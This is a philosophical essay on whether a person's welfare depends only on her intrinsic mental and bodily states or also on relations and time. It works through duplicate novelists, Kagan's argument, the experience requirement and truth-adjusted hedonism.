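# Does welfare depend only on a subject's inner states, or also on relations and time?

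## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one living it. Philosophers have argued over what it consists of since at least Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates holds that neither a life of pleasure alone nor a life of wisdom alone would be the best. Most current discussion starts from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. The appendix sorts theories of welfare into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories.

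Apart from that sorting, we can ask which facts determine how well off someone is. They may be only facts about the state of her body and mind, or they may also include facts about the world around her and about what happens at other times. *The Limits of Well-Being* (Kagan 1992) treats part of this question as one about where to draw a boundary. On some theories the boundary encloses only pleasure and pain, and on others it encloses a wider range of mental states.

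The question is about what is good in itself for a person. Exercise and time with friends may well cause a life to go better, but Heathwood (2010) points out in *Welfare* that a claim about useful causes must in the end appeal to something good in itself for the person. Similarly, a house fire makes people worse off only through its effects. What is good for a person can also differ from what makes the world better. A villain's good health is good for him, and someone may consistently add that the world would be better if he were ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a case like this to separate "good" from "good for". Welfare also differs from moral credit, since wicked people sometimes prosper.

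### Duplicates, and two novelists

A thing has an intrinsic property because of how it is in itself, and a relational property because of how it stands to something else. A woman's headache is intrinsic to her, but her being trusted by her sister is relational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes a test from David Lewis, on which perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ. Relations among a thing's own parts are also intrinsic. *A Distinction in Value*, by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, gives the example of a car having four seats. Lewis's test has some awkward cases, but they don't affect questions about welfare. For example, if numbers exist necessarily, every duplicate of a thing coexists with the number nine, though this is hardly a matter of how the thing is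 in itself.

The other term is supervenience: A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger's copy of El Greco's *A View of Toledo* that matches the original in every microphysical detail. The two canvases must have the same shape and weight, but only one was painted by El Greco, so being an El Greco does not supervene on a canvas's microphysical details.

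Suppose two novelists, Ann and Bea, are alike in body and mind at every moment of their lives. They have the same aches and pleasures, the same beliefs about their careers, and the same wish for readers who admire their books. Each receives the same admiring letters, word for word, and reads them with the same delight. Real readers wrote Ann's letters, but a forger wrote Bea's, and Bea never finds out. Can Ann be better off than Bea?

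Subject-internalism is the view that welfare supervenes on the subject's own intrinsic properties, so two subjects who share all those properties always fare equally well.

The case stipulates that Bea never finds out about the deception in order to rule out the ordinary causal route by which deceptions hurt people, so anyone who imagines her discovering the truth has changed the example. "Alike in mind" covers what the two women feel, believe and want, but not everything they know. Ann knows that readers admire her, while Bea cannot know this about herself because the readers she has in mind do not exist. Knowledge in this sense is partly relational, so a philosopher who counts it as good for people already accepts that welfare depends on more than inner states.

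A single pair of duplicates who differed in welfare would refute subject-internalism, but a single matching pair would not establish it, because some other relation might affect welfare even if the source of the letters did not. Even if duplicates never differed in welfare, we would still not know which of their inner states made their lives go well, or why. Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records the worry that such a pattern may merely indicate that one thing determines another, and not be the determination itself.

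Someone who thinks Bea is worse off need not think that every relation affects welfare. Parfit remarks that when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. This changes what can truly be said about Confucius without changing Confucius himself, and presumably he is no worse off. So a philosopher who says the forgery is bad for Bea needs to explain how it differs from the cut cheek.

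### What the main theories say about the pair

Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. In the simplest version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, and the balance of pleasure over pain determines how good a life is. Ann and Bea have the same pleasures and pains, so their lives are equally good on this theory. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* describes a similar case, in which an amateur sleuth dies wrongly believing that she has solved a child's disappearance. Hedonism implies that her failure does not in itself make her life any worse for her.

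Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. "Satisfaction" here means only that what she wants is the case, whether or not she knows it or feels satisfied. Both novelists want real admirers and believe they have them, but only Ann is right, so on this theory she is better off.

Objective-list theory holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Hooker's list of goods contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Parfit says the bad things on such a list might include being deceived, and Bea is worse off according to a list like that.

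But a theory's name does not settle whether it makes welfare depend only on inner states. A list theory whose items were all inner states would rate Ann and Bea as equally well off. So would some desire-based theories. The view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism counts only a person's preferences about features of her life that she could discern by introspection, and Ann and Bea do not differ in those features. The version he calls the Success Theory counts all her preferences about her own life, so someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if she never finds out.

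### Outside the subject, outside the time

So far the question has been whether welfare depends on anything outside the subject. A second question, which writers often conflate with the first, is whether her welfare *at a time* depends on anything outside that time.

David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, distinguishes faring well at a particular moment from faring well over a period, such as a year or a life. Momentary welfare is how well off a subject is at a time, and lifetime welfare is how well her whole life goes for her. Moment-internalism is the claim that a subject's welfare at a time depends only on what is the case at that time. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, gives a strict and a looser version of this claim. On the strict version, welfare at a time depends exclusively on the intrinsic properties of that time. On the looser version, nothing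 that occurs at any other time affects it.

Moment-internalism does not imply subject-internalism, because what is the case at noon on Tuesday includes the whole world at that time, including Ann's readers. Subject-internalism does not imply moment-internalism either, because Ann's past is part of her but not part of what is the case at noon on Tuesday. This is why the example makes the two novelists alike at every moment and not just at one, so that nothing in either woman's own history can explain a difference between them. It is therefore possible to accept both views, either one alone, or neither.

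| | Only that time matters | Other times matter too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Only the subject matters** | Simple hedonism | Hedonism with a penalty for decline |
| **The world matters too** | Desire satisfaction, counted while desire and object coincide | Sacrifice made less bad by later achievement |

Joshua Glasgow claims, as Raibley reports, that dropping from a high level of welfare to a low one is itself bad for a person. A hedonist could accept this penalty and count it at the later time. On this view, if two women felt the same mild pleasure at noon, but one had come down from bliss and the other up from misery, the first would be worse off at noon, and nothing outside either woman would contribute to the difference.

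The desire theory in the table, called concurrentism, holds that a satisfied desire benefits a subject only while she has the desire and what she desires is the case. Ann is better off than Bea on any day when she wants admirers and has them. What her readers thought last year, or will think after her death, adds nothing to her welfare today.

The remaining view draws on Douglas Portmore. According to Raibley, Portmore holds that when an earlier sacrifice makes an achievement possible, the achievement makes the sacrifice less harmful. Suppose Ann and Bea each gave up ten years of company to write books that readers would admire, and only Ann's books found such readers. On this view, Ann's lonely years were less bad for her than Bea's were for Bea, because of how readers later responded, which is a fact outside both women.

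An argument about one of these questions may not apply to the other. For example, showing that the past doesn't affect present welfare does not show that forged letters are harmless. Neither answer determines how welfare at each moment combines into the value of a whole life. Velleman thinks that a person's welfare at a moment is defined from the perspective of that moment, but he denies that the value of her life is the sum of her welfare at each moment, which makes him a holist rather than an atomist.

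### Value for its own sake

A short argument seems to establish subject-internalism without considering any cases. Welfare concerns what is good for its own sake rather than for its effects. Whatever is good for its own sake is good in itself, and whatever is good in itself is good because of its intrinsic properties. Welfare therefore does not depend on relations, including those that distinguish Ann from Bea.

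The middle step conflates two distinctions that Christine Korsgaard separated in 1983, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake rather than merely as a means. It has intrinsic value if it is valuable because of its intrinsic properties rather than its relations. Something might therefore have final value because of a relation. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An exact copy would not have the same value, so the dress's value depends on its history, but an admirer need not treat the dress as a means to anything. In "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998), Shelly Kagan suggests the same of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

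Korsgaard's own argument for this conclusion is less secure. She reasoned that our ends get their value from our interest in them, and so from a source outside the ends themselves. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that "source" could mean either what gives a thing its value or the features that its value depends on. The conventions of chess make a move admissible, but its admissibility depends on the position on the board. Similarly, a desire might give a thing value solely because of the thing's intrinsic features. In the case of welfare, even if we know that something is good for Ann because she wants it, we don't yet know whether what she wants is a calm mind or a real readership.

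Monroe Beardsley used the example of a rare stamp to argue against final value of this kind. The stamp cannot be valuable for its own sake, he argued, because the Post Office could remove its value without altering it, by printing a few hundred million more. Many people are drawn to the same reasoning about Bea, that she cannot be worse off if swapping the letter-writers would not alter her. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say of the stamp, this reasoning assumes that value for its own sake must rest on the properties a thing has in itself, which is the claim in dispute.

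A more careful defender of the old view assigns the value to a state of affairs, that Diana's dress exists, rather than to the dress itself. The relation to Diana is then internal to the thing that has value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, since if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open the possibility that all final value rests on intrinsic properties, since the answer depends partly on what sort of thing can have final value.

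Whether all final value is intrinsic to its bearer hardly matters for welfare. Suppose the bearer of value is the state of Ann's being admired by real readers. The readers are part of that state, though not of Ann, so the state's value can be intrinsic to it. Someone can therefore believe that all final value is intrinsic to its bearer and still believe that Ann is better off than Bea.

That defeats the short argument but doesn't show that Ann is better off. Even if the dress is valuable, its value isn't good *for* the dress, so what is true of value may not be true of benefits. In his 1992 paper, Kagan allows that final value can depend on relations but argues that what benefits a person must make a difference in that person.

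### The other "internalism"

Many writers on welfare use "internalism about a person's good" for a claim that has little to do with duplicates. Peter Railton gave an early statement of it in 1986, which Alwood (2023) quotes in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*. Railton held that nothing is intrinsically valuable for a person unless it is tied to something that would attract them to some degree, at least if they were thinking rationally and knew the facts. Connie Rosati wrote that a person's good must be "made for" or "suited to" her. A less confusing name for this family of claims is the resonance constraint, the requirement that what is good for a subject connect with what she cares about or could care about.

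A theory can meet either the resonance constraint or subject-internalism without meeting the other. Desire-satisfaction theory meets the resonance constraint about as fully as any theory could, yet it implies that Ann and Bea differ in welfare. Heathwood imagines a mountaineer who has little interest in pleasure and would give it up to climb the world's tallest peaks. Hedonism still measures her welfare by her pleasures. This is consistent with subject-internalism, but it seems to violate the resonance constraint if that constraint is about her desires.

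Alwood separates several readings: that a good must fit the person, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her cold, and that she has authority over whether it is good for her. He rejects the ban on alienation with the case of John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Some of John's mundane desires are satisfied, and he sincerely reports that this does nothing for him. If the desire theory is right, John repeatedly benefits while remaining alienated from the benefit, so even someone who holds that theory has to admit that a person can benefit from something he is alienated from. Alwood does find it plausible that nobody can benefit from something she is *completely* alienated from, but he thinks a hedonist can accept that too.

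Alwood starts from the reading on which a good must not leave the person cold and arrives at the experience requirement, the claim that nothing affects welfare unless it affects the subject's experience. In the novelists' case, this implies that the forgery cannot make Bea worse off. The requirement is stricter than subject-internalism, which allows that a heart defect could be bad for Bea even if it never altered her experience, because a duplicate of her would have the defect too.

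## The view that only a person's own inner states can benefit her

Kagan's 1992 paper contains an argument for subject-internalism that starts from what a person is. Theories on which facts outside the mind affect well-being can seem to count too many facts as relevant, and Kagan considers the case for retreating from them. Richard Chappell's *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009) discusses an example of this problem from John Bronsteen and his co-authors. Sheila, an environmentalist, idly hopes that a rare squirrel in Sri Lanka will avoid extinction. If getting what we want always benefits us, the squirrel's survival makes Sheila better off even if she never hears about it, which is hard to believe.

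In outline, Kagan's argument runs as follows:

1. Facts about how well off a person is are facts about that person.
2. A person simply is a body and a mind.
3. Facts about how well off a person is are therefore facts about her body and mind.
4. So whatever is good for her in itself must make an intrinsic difference in her.

Kagan adds that a change in someone's relations alone could not benefit him, because "there would be nothing in it for him" (quoted in Chappell, *Welfare and the Good Life*, 2005).

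Kagan claims that the benefit to a person consists in an intrinsic difference in her. On this reading of "make an intrinsic difference", Ann's readers only cause what is good for her, namely her delight in their letters. Bea has exactly the same delight, so she is exactly as well off. If causing an intrinsic difference were enough, the readers' admiration might itself be good for Ann, and she could still be better off than Bea.

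### The body as well as the mind

The journal first printed the paper's premise as "A person simply is a collection of mental states", and an *Erratum* in the next issue corrected this to "a body and a mind". The misprinted premise would have limited benefits to mental states, but the corrected one includes the body, so health or physical strength could be good for someone in itself.

Bronsteen rejects this. In his reply to Chappell, he counts good health, along with money and fame, as a means to good experience. Kagan's argument doesn't settle the question, since it limits benefits to a person's inner states without specifying which of those states are beneficial. In *Do I make a difference?* (2011), Kagan allows that well-being may have components beyond a person's experiences, though he thinks pleasure and the absence of pain are undeniably an important part of it.

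Someone can also reject hedonism and still hold that only states of mind benefit a person. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, cites James Griffin's example of Freud, who in his last illness refused pain medication because it dulled his thinking. If the choice was good for Freud, simple hedonism is false, but the benefit was still a state of his own mind. So Chappell is too quick to presume that only hedonists will believe that welfare supervenes on intrinsic properties. This objection assumes that states of mind are intrinsic to the person, which is open to dispute for beliefs.

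### A person and her life

A person may be only a body and a mind, but Kagan says in a footnote that it is much less plausible that her life consists only of these. Ann's readers are not part of her body or mind, but any full account of her life would mention them. Kagan therefore suggests that being well off might be different from having a life that goes well. He developed this idea in *Me and My Life* (1994), arguing that philosophers have confused the two and that different standards may apply to each. On this view, Ann and Bea are equally well off, but Ann's life may go better than Bea's.

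Kagan distinguishes how well off a person is from how well her life goes, and we could assess both over the same period. In the years when the letters arrive, Bea may be as well off as Ann while her life goes worse. This differs from the distinction between momentary and lifetime welfare. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman treats judgments about a moment and about a whole life as judgments of the person's welfare.

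The distinction helps with a question Chappell puts to Bronsteen. Bronsteen agrees that people can rationally prefer that their friends not mock them in secret. But he thinks this preference, like Sheila's hope for the squirrel, is for something other than one's own well-being. Chappell asks for whose sake it would be good if nobody mocked us. It is hardly for our friends' sake, so if it is good for anyone, it must be good for us. Kagan could answer that it is good for our lives without making us better off.

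Kagan acknowledges a drawback of this answer. If well-being is so limited in extent, he says, it may also be limited in significance, and pursuing personal goods outside ourselves will often be far more important than pursuing inner ones. On this view, the forgery leaves Bea no worse off, but she may lack something more important than well-being.

Chappell was at first attracted to Kagan's distinction. In *Methods for Analyzing Well-Being* (2005), he was inclined to say that successes a person never learns of don't make her better off, although someone who loved her might still wish her success in life. But he also wondered what the new terms would achieve. He believed that we should maximize welfare, and if he accepted the distinction, he would instead say that we should maximize inner and external personal goods together, which is what he had always meant by "welfare."

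Suppose a friend of Bea's could either give her a slightly more pleasant afternoon or find real readers to write the letters, a change Bea would not notice. Kagan's concession allows the friend to choose the real readers for Bea's sake. A desire theorist would probably recommend the same. If Kagan and the desire theorist agree about what to want for Bea, their disagreement about whether she would be "better off" looks largely verbal. In Kagan's defence, the distinction would explain why someone might feel both that the forgery takes nothing from Bea and that it is a misfortune in her life.

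### Two senses of "affect"

Kagan says that a benefit must affect the person, and Chappell thinks the argument goes wrong here. An event can affect someone by altering her intrinsic properties, or in the sense that she has self-interested reasons to care about it. Chappell's main target in 2009 is the claim by Bronsteen and his co-authors that what we never experience does not affect our lives. But he suspects Kagan of a similar mistake, and an update to *Welfare and the Good Life* says outright that Kagan's argument equivocates.

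The faulty reasoning would be that what benefits Ann affects her, and what affects her changes her, so what benefits her changes her. The first premise is a truism if "affects" means "gives her self-interested reasons to care", but then the second premise needs an argument. If "affects" means "alters her intrinsic properties", the second premise is a truism, but the first is the claim in dispute.

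Kagan has a good reply to the charge of equivocation as stated. He specifies that by "affect" he means a difference in the person's intrinsic properties, and that relational changes are not enough. An argument that uses the word only in this sense does not equivocate.

But the reply leaves Kagan's premise without support. He finds it extremely plausible that a benefit must involve the person's intrinsic properties, but admits he has no argument for this. The premise is also so close to the conclusion that anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. Chappell's distinction suggests that the premise seems so plausible because we may hear it as the truism that a benefit must make a difference to how the person fares. We can test whether we accept the premise itself by dropping the word "affect" and asking whether Ann could be better off than Bea without differing from her intrinsically.

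Kagan could support his premise by pointing out that it explains why Parfit's cut cheek did not harm Confucius and why the squirrel does not benefit Sheila. But as Chappell points out, Parfit's Success Theory also excludes the squirrel, because Sheila's hope is not about her own life. Bronsteen replies that this boundary is unclear. Sheila might donate money to protect the squirrels, or go to Sri Lanka and care for them as though they were her family. At some point a success theorist has to say that their survival has become good for her, but Bronsteen thinks her efforts have nothing to do with why we dismissed the squirrel. He says we dismissed it because it so obviously made no difference to her experience.

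Chappell accepts that the boundary is a matter of degree, and suggests weighting desires by how central they are to a person's life. He also suspects that most people would change their minds about the squirrels if Sheila had devoted much of her life's work to them. Neither he nor Bronsteen offers survey evidence for his view of what people think. A theory can exclude the idle hope without limiting welfare to inner states, so the squirrel example gives Kagan's premise only modest support.

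### Facts about a person

The argument has another gap, which doesn't depend on the word "affect". Kagan moves from facts about a person's body and mind to intrinsic differences in her, but many facts about a body are relational. Ann's body may be in Lisbon, for example, or taller than her sister's. Similarly, it is a fact about Ann that real readers admire her. So someone can agree that facts about welfare are facts about the person, and that a person is a body and a mind, and still think Ann is better off than Bea.

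The 1994 paper has a similar problem. In a line that Alwood quotes from it, Kagan says that well-being is a state of the individual person. But being married and being in debt are also states of a person, and neither depends only on her intrinsic properties.

A defender of Kagan could reply that these facts are only partly about the person. Ann's being admired is also a fact about her readers, whereas how well off she is should be a fact about her alone. This reply has some plausibility, since a question about how Ann is doing doesn't sound like a question about her readers. But it changes the argument's original premise. Almost everyone accepts that facts about Ann's welfare are facts about Ann, but subject-internalists and their opponents disagree about whether they are facts about Ann *alone*.

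The idea that a person's good must belong to her can also be understood in other ways. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2020) argues that "good for" expresses no distinctive and useful evaluative concept, but he distinguishes two things philosophers might mean by calling this value "subject-relative". They might mean that what makes something good for you must involve some relation to you, or that the value itself is relative to you. Neither claim requires the good-making properties to be intrinsic to you. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* instead considers a version of the resonance constraint. Real readers could be good for Ann in all of these ways, even though they are not part of her.

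In *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), Kagan explores the idea that being well off consists in taking pleasure in things that really are good, which seems to fit poorly with his 1992 conclusion. If readers' admiration is one of those things, Ann has it and enjoys it, while Bea enjoys only the appearance of it.

### The experience requirement

Another argument that Bea is no worse off starts from experience and needs no claim about what a person is. According to Hawkins, Griffin coined the phrase "experience requirement" in *Well-Being* (1986), while discussing the move from mental-state theories to desire theories. He rejected the requirement because someone who wants to accomplish something does not merely want a sense of accomplishment. Philosophers have since used the phrase for several claims, most of which do not imply subject-internalism.

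L. W. Sumner describes his theory as restoring the experience requirement. He thinks that welfare is authentic happiness, where happiness involves both judging one's life to be good and feeling good. It is authentic only if it does not depend on false information or on values that are not the person's own. Hawkins points out that, on this theory, a person can be worse off than she thinks but never better off. Bea's happiness depends on a false belief about who wrote the letters, so Sumner can say that she is worse off than Ann. He requires a good life to contain good experience, which is compatible with there being other requirements.

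Hawkins would prefer to use the phrase for the claim that whatever affects a person's welfare must enter her experience. Sumner's theory conflicts with this claim, since it allows facts a person is unaware of to make her worse off. But even this claim does not imply that Ann and Bea fare equally well. Hawkins describes, without defending, a view she calls the conditional value thesis, on which certain states of affairs are good for a person, but only if she knows about them. On this view, Ann has a good that Bea lacks, because only Ann knows that she has real admirers.

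Alwood proposes that something is good for a person only if she has positive feelings about it. He notes that objective-list theorists could accept this by making pleasure part of every item on their lists. Such a theorist could count friendship as a good only when the friendship is real and the person enjoys it. On this view, someone with false friends would miss out on this good, however much she enjoyed their company.

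To derive subject-internalism, we need the stronger claim that two people cannot differ in welfare unless their experiences feel different to them. If how an experience feels depends only on the subject's intrinsic properties, then duplicates always fare equally well. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues that the experience requirement is the right motivation for hedonism. He words it as the requirement that something benefits or harms a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. Taken literally, even that is too weak, because real readers affect Ann's experience by writing to her. A hedonist must add that the benefit lies wholly in the experience.

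Alwood gives several arguments for the requirement and reports that Eden Lin has rejected all of them. One extends Kagan's claim that well-being is a state of the person. If her well-being changes, she must change, and Alwood suggests adding that she must be able to be aware of the change. But the first part of this argument doesn't account for relational states such as being in debt, and Kagan's own premise about the body gives us no reason to accept the addition.

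Bramble argues that the requirement best explains why nothing that happens after a person's death can benefit or harm her. Heathwood's impression, in *Posthumous Harm* (2025), is that most people, when asked, are inclined to deny that such benefits and harms are possible. But Chappell offers a simpler explanation of why they would be right, which is that only things that presently exist can be harmed or benefited. This would rule out posthumous harm without implying anything about Ann and Bea, who are both alive when the letters arrive.

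Willem van der Deijl has argued for the experience requirement from the claim that only sentient beings have a welfare. The requirement would explain why nothing is good or bad for a rock. Lin replies that the right kind of theory can explain this without the requirement, and Sumner's theory seems to do so. If nobody can fare well without being happy, a rock cannot fare well, but Bea can still be worse off than Ann. The claim about sentience is also disputed. Mogensen reports in *Once More Without Feeling* that a growing number of philosophers, including Kagan, doubt that a being must be conscious to have moral standing, and that most of the recent discussion concerns whether it must be conscious to have a welfare.

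Alwood finds these arguments plausible despite Lin's criticisms. He also thinks Lin has overlooked the consideration that nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it. But Ann is not indifferent to having real readers, so this consideration supports Alwood's own condition on benefits but does not show that Ann and Bea are equally well off.

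## Theories of happiness that still depend on the world and on time

Someone who thinks every benefit must involve a good feeling may still think it matters what the feeling is about. Ann and Bea take equal delight in their letters, but only Ann's delight is about readers who exist. Several theories of happiness give weight to this difference, so a theory can base welfare on feeling and still reject subject-internalism.

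### Pleasures that are about something

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasure from attitudinal pleasure. Sensory pleasure is a feeling, like the pleasure of lying in a warm bath. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased that something is so, for example that one's sister has recovered.

The classical utilitarians thought of pleasures as feelings, but they offered two accounts of what makes a feeling pleasant. Sumner (1992) explains in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* that Bentham believed all pleasures share a positive tone that we recognize but cannot analyze. James Mill also described pleasures as the sensations we like to prolong, which allows them to have nothing else in common. On both accounts, Sumner points out, pleasures include nothing outside the mind.

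Attitudinal pleasures have objects, which may lie outside the person. Heathwood (2014), in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, holds that to be pleased that you got a raise is to want the raise while seeing that you got it. You can see that you got a raise only if you did get one. Read strictly, Heathwood's account implies that Bea isn't pleased that readers admire her, although she seems to herself to be.

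Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, uses "taking pleasure in" more loosely, to mean having a pleasant experience that represents something, whether or not that thing exists, so a daydreamer can take pleasure in having a flying car. The object of a pleasure also differs from its cause. Solar flares could cause someone pleasure without that person taking pleasure in solar flares. In Bea's case, the forger causes her pleasure, but its object is readers' admiration. In this sense both novelists take pleasure in being admired, and a theory that ranks Ann higher must also take into account whether the admiration is real.

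Some philosophers doubt that attitudinal pleasure is pleasure. Mason (2007), in *Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that a pleasure can lack any feel, and suggests that Feldman treat the attitude itself as having one. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, says that being pleased about something may produce or accompany pleasure, but does not seem to be a pleasure itself. If he is right, a hedonist can ignore what Bea is pleased about and count only how she feels.

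### Discounting pleasure in what is false

Feldman describes a truth-adjusted hedonism on which only pleasure is good for us, but pleasure in something true is better than pleasure in something false. In Berkovski's (2012) version, from *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, a pleasure of intensity *I* contributes *I* to welfare if its object is true and *I* × *n* if it is false, where *n* is between 0 and 1 and substantially less than 1.

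Suppose that one morning each novelist takes pleasure in being admired and in the taste of her coffee, for equal lengths of time, and that *n* is 0.2.

| Pleasure | Intensity | Contribution for Ann | Contribution for Bea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being admired by readers | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| The taste of coffee | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Under simple hedonism, both women have a total of 14. Bea's truth-adjusted total is lower by 8, solely because she has no real readers.

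Applying the rule requires knowing exactly what a person enjoys. Berkovski imagines someone eating a delicious "cheesecake" made of chicken. The eater is mistaken if what they enjoy is eating a cheesecake, but not if they enjoy only the taste. Similarly, Bea might get 6 of her 10 units from the warmth of the prose, which is real, and only 4 from being admired. Her total would then be 10.8 rather than 6. She may not be able to tell how much of her delight comes from each, and the rule doesn't help her work it out.

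In another of Berkovski's examples, a tennis fan is thrilled to shake Roger Federer's hand in 2008 and learns in 2009 that the man was a lookalike. The rule reduces what the thrill contributed to the fan's welfare, but not how intense it was. The contribution is smaller because the man was a lookalike, not because the fan found out. But if Ann is pleased today that her novel will still be in print in ten years, whether her pleasure has a true object depends on what publishers do then. Truth-adjusted hedonism can therefore conflict with moment-internalism as well as subject-internalism.

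Feldman also considers a desert-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure counts for more when its object deserves our pleasure. As Bramble explains it, friendship, knowledge and beauty may be very worthy objects, and bodily sensations much less so. This adjustment could give Ann's and Bea's pleasures the same weight, because being admired by readers is presumably just as worthy an object of pleasure when it isn't happening. But the worth of some objects depends on the facts. If Ann enjoys a rival's disgrace, it may matter whether the rival did anything disgraceful.

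Philosophers disagree about whether these views are still forms of hedonism. Berkovski develops G. E. Moore's 1903 objection to J. S. Mill that if two equally intense pleasures differ in value because of their objects, something besides pleasure affects the value of a life. Feldman suggests counting the object as part of the episode of pleasure, so that the episode's value still depends on its intrinsic features. But, as with the state of Ann's being admired, that doesn't make the value depend on Ann's intrinsic features.

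Pallies accepts that truth-adjusted hedonism is hedonism, since on that view only pleasures are good for us. His own theory is that whatever we are disposed to take pleasure in is itself good for us. Suppose all of Ann's letters were lost in the post and she had no other news of her readers. On truth-adjusted hedonism, their admiration would not benefit her, because she would have no pleasure to adjust. On Pallies's theory, the admiration would still be good for her.

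The review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Feldman never properly answers the worry that adjusted views abandon hedonism's guiding idea, that only more pleasure or less pain makes a life better. Berkovski concludes that the adjustments make hedonism indistinguishable from its rivals. I think this is right about the simple hedonist's reasons for being a hedonist, but whether the adjusted view counts as hedonism doesn't matter here, because it still makes Bea's welfare depend on whether she has readers.

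A simple hedonist can reply with Berkovski's case of Silvio, who develops cancer but dies in a car accident before having any symptoms. The tumours seem not to have made him worse off, and the hedonist says the same of the forgery. But a truth-adjusted hedonist can agree about the tumours, because she would discount only Silvio's pleasure in being healthy, if he took any. The example supports simple hedonism only if we also think this pleasure was worth as much as it would have been had he been healthy.

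### Authentic happiness and enjoying the good

Sumner's theory of authentic happiness also ranks Ann above Bea, but it assesses a person's satisfaction with her life rather than each pleasure separately. That satisfaction must be informed, though a harmless mistake, such as one about the height of a mountain, would not matter. If Bea is satisfied with her life largely because she thinks she has readers, her mistake casts doubt on all of that satisfaction, whereas truth-adjusted hedonism would discount her pleasure in being admired but not her pleasure in her garden.

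Her satisfaction must also be autonomous, and whether her values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them. Two women might be equally content today with lives of service, though one chose this life after reflection and the other accepted it under persistent pressure from her family. If only the first woman's contentment is autonomous, their welfare today depends on the past. This conflicts with moment-internalism, but not obviously with subject-internalism, because the difference lies in the women's own histories.

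A simple hedonist would say that both requirements come from confusing good happiness with secure happiness. False beliefs and borrowed values often lead to disappointment, which is a reason to avoid them. If the disappointment never comes, he sees no reason to count the happiness for less. Sumner's defender has to say that something is already wrong with Bea's satisfaction, even if it lasts until her death.

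Kagan later proposed that well-being consists in enjoying the good. On this view, a person must believe that what she enjoys is good, and how well off she is depends on how much pleasure she takes, how valuable the good is, and how fully she possesses it.

The relational part is possession, at least for some goods. Bea doesn't possess the admiration she delights in, so her delight contributes nothing to her well-being, whereas truth-adjusted hedonism still gave her 2 units for it. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, draws attention to this kind of difference between theories that require some further property for any benefit and theories that let the property affect only the size of the benefit. He develops a hedonism of the second kind, on which the worth of what we enjoy affects how much the enjoyment benefits us, but he thinks another theory is more faithful to the principle that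 enjoyment is the good.

Hurka (2019) says in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* that theories like Kagan's apply Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have alone. Pleasure alone and a good alone might each be worth little to someone, while enjoying the good is worth a great deal. Hooker denies that the elements of well-being must be combined. On his view, Bea's delight is good for her simply as pleasure, and she is worse off than Ann only if she lacks some other good, such as significant achievement.

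Bramble gives a hedonist's objection to combined views. Suppose someone benefits from having fame and pleasure together, then unknowingly loses the fame but keeps the pleasure. On a combined view, this loss harms her even though her experience hasn't changed. So requiring some pleasure in every benefit doesn't satisfy the experience requirement as Bramble understands it. The objection shows that hedonism is incompatible with Kagan's view, but it gives Kagan no reason to change his mind unless he already accepts that requirement.

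### Twin Earth and the objects of pleasure

So far we have assumed that Ann and Bea take pleasure in the same thing. Content externalism, the view that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings, puts this in doubt.

In the best-known example, from "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and her twin could have been alike in every inner respect relevant to their use of the word "water". Yet Putnam held that her word referred to H₂O and her twin's to XYZ. (Human bodies contain water, so the two are not perfect duplicates, but the example works as well with a substance found only outside the body.) Tyler Burge and others extended the idea from the meanings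 of words to the contents of thoughts.

If content externalists are right, duplicates can be pleased about different things. A thirsty woman on Earth is pleased that she has water, while her twin is pleased that she has XYZ. Ann may be pleased that Clara, a reader in Leeds, loved her book. Bea's letter has the same name and address, but there is no Clara for her to be pleased about. Content externalism therefore complicates the claim that the novelists have the same beliefs and pleasures. A subject-internalist can respond by counting only the aspects of thoughts that duplicates must share.

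Berkovski defines standard hedonism as the view that people with exactly the same pleasures have the same welfare. He notes that a hedonist might distinguish pleasure in seeing the White House from equally intense pleasure in seeing a replica. Ann and Bea would then have different pleasures, and standard hedonism would no longer imply that they fare equally well. Berkovski observes that this requires revising the concept of pleasure. A hedonist who makes this distinction also gives up the claim that welfare supervenes on facts about the subject's psychology, at least if those facts exclude the subject's surroundings.

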